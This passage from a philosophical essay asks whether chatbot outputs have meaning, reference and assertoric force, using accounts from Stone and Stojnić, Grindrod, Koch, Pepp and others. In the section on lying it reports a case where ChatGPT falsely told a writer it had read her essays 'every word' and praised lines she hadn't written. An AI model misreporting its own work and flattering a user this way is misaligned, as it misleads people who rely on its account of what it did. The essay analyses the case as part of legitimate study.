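They could reply that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, and that a state which separates two uses of "bat" needn't be about bats. That may be right, but it is a different argument. It doesn't rely on the examples of ambiguity, and the dispute becomes about how any state inside a network can be about something in the world.

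### Rats and cats

Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they deny that words need such intentions to have meaning, and they draw their main evidence from people.

Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "rats". She has said something false and will lose the point. Nobody would say that her sentence was meaningless, or that "rats" meant cats, even though she never intended to say anything about rats. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

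According to Stone and Stojnić, the contestant's word is "rats" because of the process that produced it. Her brain selected that item from her store of words, and its history goes back through other speakers to whoever first used it. Selection is automatic and can go wrong without her noticing. Their account also explains Sita's mistake, since she selected the word for the animal. But her intention and her selection agree, so the bat example doesn't show which of the two theories is right. When intention and selection differ, as in a slip, our judgement seems to follow the selection.

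Stone and Stojnić think a trained network also selects items with a suitable history, so its outputs contain English words with their usual meanings. They compare the network to a chess program, which makes real chess moves although it follows the rules without intending to.

Stone and Stojnić also treat pronouns as a matter of rules. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the poking was a response to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is comparing two things that happened to him. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", readers tend to think that the writer has called Reagan "her" by mistake, although it would make much better sense for Bush to worship Thatcher. The sentence still sounds wrong even if the writer explains that she meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English links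 the pronoun to the name in the matching position, whatever the speaker intends.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the quiz contestant is a poor analogy for a chatbot. She intended to speak English, to answer the question and to say something about an animal, and she got only one word wrong. Her slip shows that a word can have a meaning its speaker didn't intend, but not that a system with no intentions at all can produce words.

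Ambiguity is another difficulty. We can apply the rule for "him" only once we know whether the sentence describes a response or a comparison, and Stone and Stojnić treat these as two different structures with the same wording. "She left the company in a strong position" also has two structures. A journalist who writes it has presumably built one of them, but a network might have built one or kept both active, as "rabbit" and "habit" were. On their theory, we would then need experiments to find out whether the model's sentence has a single meaning, and the answer could vary from one reply to the next.

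### Borrowed words

Stone and Stojnić's appeal to the history of words belongs to a tradition called *externalism*, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Kurt Gödel, who proved it. Although her only belief about Peano is wrong, she refers to him because she got his name from people who used it for him.

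Jumbly Grindrod applies two theories of this kind to language models. Gareth Evans distinguished between the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal directly with the named thing and can add to what people know about it, and the *consumers*, who rely on the producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use, because training has given them the information a community associates with each name. Models depend on us, but no more than we depend on the ancient Greeks who met Aristotle.

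Ruth Millikan held that people keep repeating a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that each new use gets its meaning from this history. The ant's trail has no such history, but a model writes a word partly because of how that word functioned in its training texts. Grindrod concludes that communicative intentions may be "one route to meaning" and that model outputs get their meaning in another way.

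Grindrod admits that his account needs more work to handle ambiguous and context-dependent words. Evans thought that because many people share names, a speaker must intend to take part in one naming practice rather than another, but Grindrod drops this condition. Theorists who appeal to features of the situation instead of intentions usually mention pointing, tone of voice and what the speakers can see. A text-based chatbot has little or no access to these.

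Jessica Pepp divides the sources of meaning in a similar way in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*. On her account, human speech gets meaning from both the speaker's beliefs and intentions and the language, while a model's text gets it only from the language. She argues that people who call the model's meaning an illusion overlook what the language contributes. She defends the corresponding claim about names in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), which starts from Keith Donnellan's and Saul Kripke's attacks on the idea that a name refers to whatever fits a description. Pepp's division explains why a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" isn't gibberish. It is less helpful with the sentence about the company, because English allows both readings and doesn't determine which one applies.

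Steffen Koch gives the most detailed argument about names in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, which assumes that models have no mental states and asks only what their words refer to. He starts from Kripke's theory that someone first gives a name to a person or thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark does not have this intention, so he has started a new practice.

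Koch thinks the intention to use a word as earlier speakers did matters only because it keeps the new use in line with the old one. People need this intention because they are free to use the word differently. A model can't decide to apply an old name to something new, and its developers have built it to use words as the training texts use them, so its design keeps its use in line with earlier use without the intention.

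Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this needlessly controversial. He points out that he can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and that "mbwa" still refers to dogs when he does. He argues that this requires only some sensitivity to the grammar, which models have. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that even this requires an intention to speak the language, since a cough that happens to sound like "go" isn't a word. The reply may be correct, but it creates a problem for Koch. If a model's design can replace the intention to keep a name's reference, Green can say that it also replaces the intention to speak Swahili.

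Shared names are a harder case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. A theory that ties a name to its main source in the training data might imply that the chatbot is talking about the boxer Muhammad Ali. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this objection against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, but it affects Koch too. Koch could reply that the chatbot got the name from the customer's file. He would then have to explain what connects this use of "Muhammad" to the file rather than to the thousands of other Muhammads in the training texts. For a human clerk, the obvious answer is that she intends to refer to the customer.

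The intention behind a model's output could also belong to the people who built the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models join Kripke's chains and derives the meaning of their outputs from their designers' intentions. Stone and Stojnić accept a similar view of a bank's form letter, because its writers decided what each part should convey. But no engineer decided whom a chatbot would refer to as Muhammad in a particular conversation.

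### Who is Marion Starlight?

When a model invents a name, the name can't get its meaning from the training texts, because nobody has used it before. Lederman and Mahowald raised this problem in 2024 for the view that a model's words get their meaning from those texts, much as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. They asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and state some facts about that person. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

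This sounds like Robespierre. If the name "Marion Starlight" refers to him, it can't have inherited that reference, because no training text used that name for him. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that GPT-4 may have had a limited form of agency, with beliefs, desires and intentions in the interpretationist's sense, because this would easily explain the case. GPT-4 could have wanted to complete the task, chosen Robespierre and intended the new name to stand for him.

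Stone and Stojnić reply with the case of a human player who writes much the same text but misremembers her history and is thinking of Paul Barras, another politician of the period. They claim that her text is still about Robespierre. If they are right, the facts in the text determine whom it is about, and GPT-4 needs no intention to write about him either. But the task was to rename somebody, and the player renamed Barras, so one could equally say that she wrote falsehoods about him, just as Lucy did about Peano.

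Koch's theory could also explain how "Marion Starlight" refers to someone, because it allows people to introduce a name with a description. The ordinary words in GPT-4's text could inherit their meanings from the training texts, and the name would then refer to whoever fits the description. But if one detail of the description were wrong, it would fit nobody, and most readers would still think of Robespierre.

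Researchers could test whether GPT-4 had already chosen Robespierre when it introduced the name "Marion Starlight" by stopping its text right after the name, making many copies and asking each who Marion Starlight is. The secret-number games suggest that the answers might vary. If some copies named Robespierre and others Marie Antoinette, GPT-4 had no settled intention to refer to Robespierre when it introduced the name, and the name came to refer to him, if it ever did, only as the facts accumulated. If nearly all of them named Robespierre, Lederman and Mahowald's explanation would be more plausible.

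### Can a model assert or lie?

In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and praised lines she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić discuss the exchange because they think critics can call a reply like this false only if the chatbot's words have meanings.

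Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it wasn't, strictly speaking. Guinzburg gave the words a meaning, and what she took them to mean was false. On their view, a model that lacks the right intentions asserts nothing, so it can't lie. People can't learn from its testimony, but they can still learn from its outputs, much as they learn from a thermometer.

Stone and Stojnić hold that the reply was false but leave open whether ChatGPT asserted it. A faulty departure board can display a false sentence about the 9.15 without lying. Grindrod also sets aside the question of what acts a model performs with its words, and Koch allows that there may be some it can't perform. Their theories give a model's words content, but they don't supply the other things a lie requires, which are a belief that the words are false and an aim to deceive. Lederman and Mahowald's hypothesis could supply both.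 ChatGPT would have lied to Guinzburg if the best explanation of what it wrote were that it believed it hadn't opened the essays and wanted her to think it had.

The MASK benchmark checks for contradictions between a model's answers. Two strings of letters can't contradict each other unless they mean something, so the test assumes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong, at least about the models it tests. Stone, Stojnić, Grindrod and Koch can all accept that the answers contradict each other without accepting that the model lied.

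### "Which did you mean?"

A reader puzzled by "She left the company in a strong position" can ask the chatbot whether it meant that the company or the woman was in a strong position. If it answers "The company," the reader has to decide how to treat that answer. When Sita says that she meant the animal, we normally take her word for it because she is reporting an intention she had. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the chatbot had no such intention, and its answer is more text for the reader to interpret. According to Stone and Stojnić, the sentence's meaning depends on the structure the network selected, and the chatbot's answer could be wrong about that structure, as a person can be wrong about what she has just said.

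Repeating the question would show whether the answer is stable. If the chatbot answered "the company" in 55 of 100 copies of the conversation and "the woman" in 45, it would be hard to believe that it was reporting a choice in any of them, for the same reason as in the secret-number games. If it answered "the company" in 98, it might have made a choice, or it might read the sentence that way whoever wrote it. To find out, one could show it the same paragraph as somebody else's work and ask what the author meant. If it again answered "the company" 98 times out of 100, its answer about its own sentence would be no special evidence of how it came to write it.

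Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson, who has argued that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can determine what an earlier word referred to. If this also applies to whole phrases, the chatbot's answer, "The company", helps determine what the sentence meant rather than reporting it. The same sentence could then have different meanings in two copies of one conversation, depending on which answer the program happened to generate. Few people would accept this about the journalist, who meant one thing or the other before anyone asked her.
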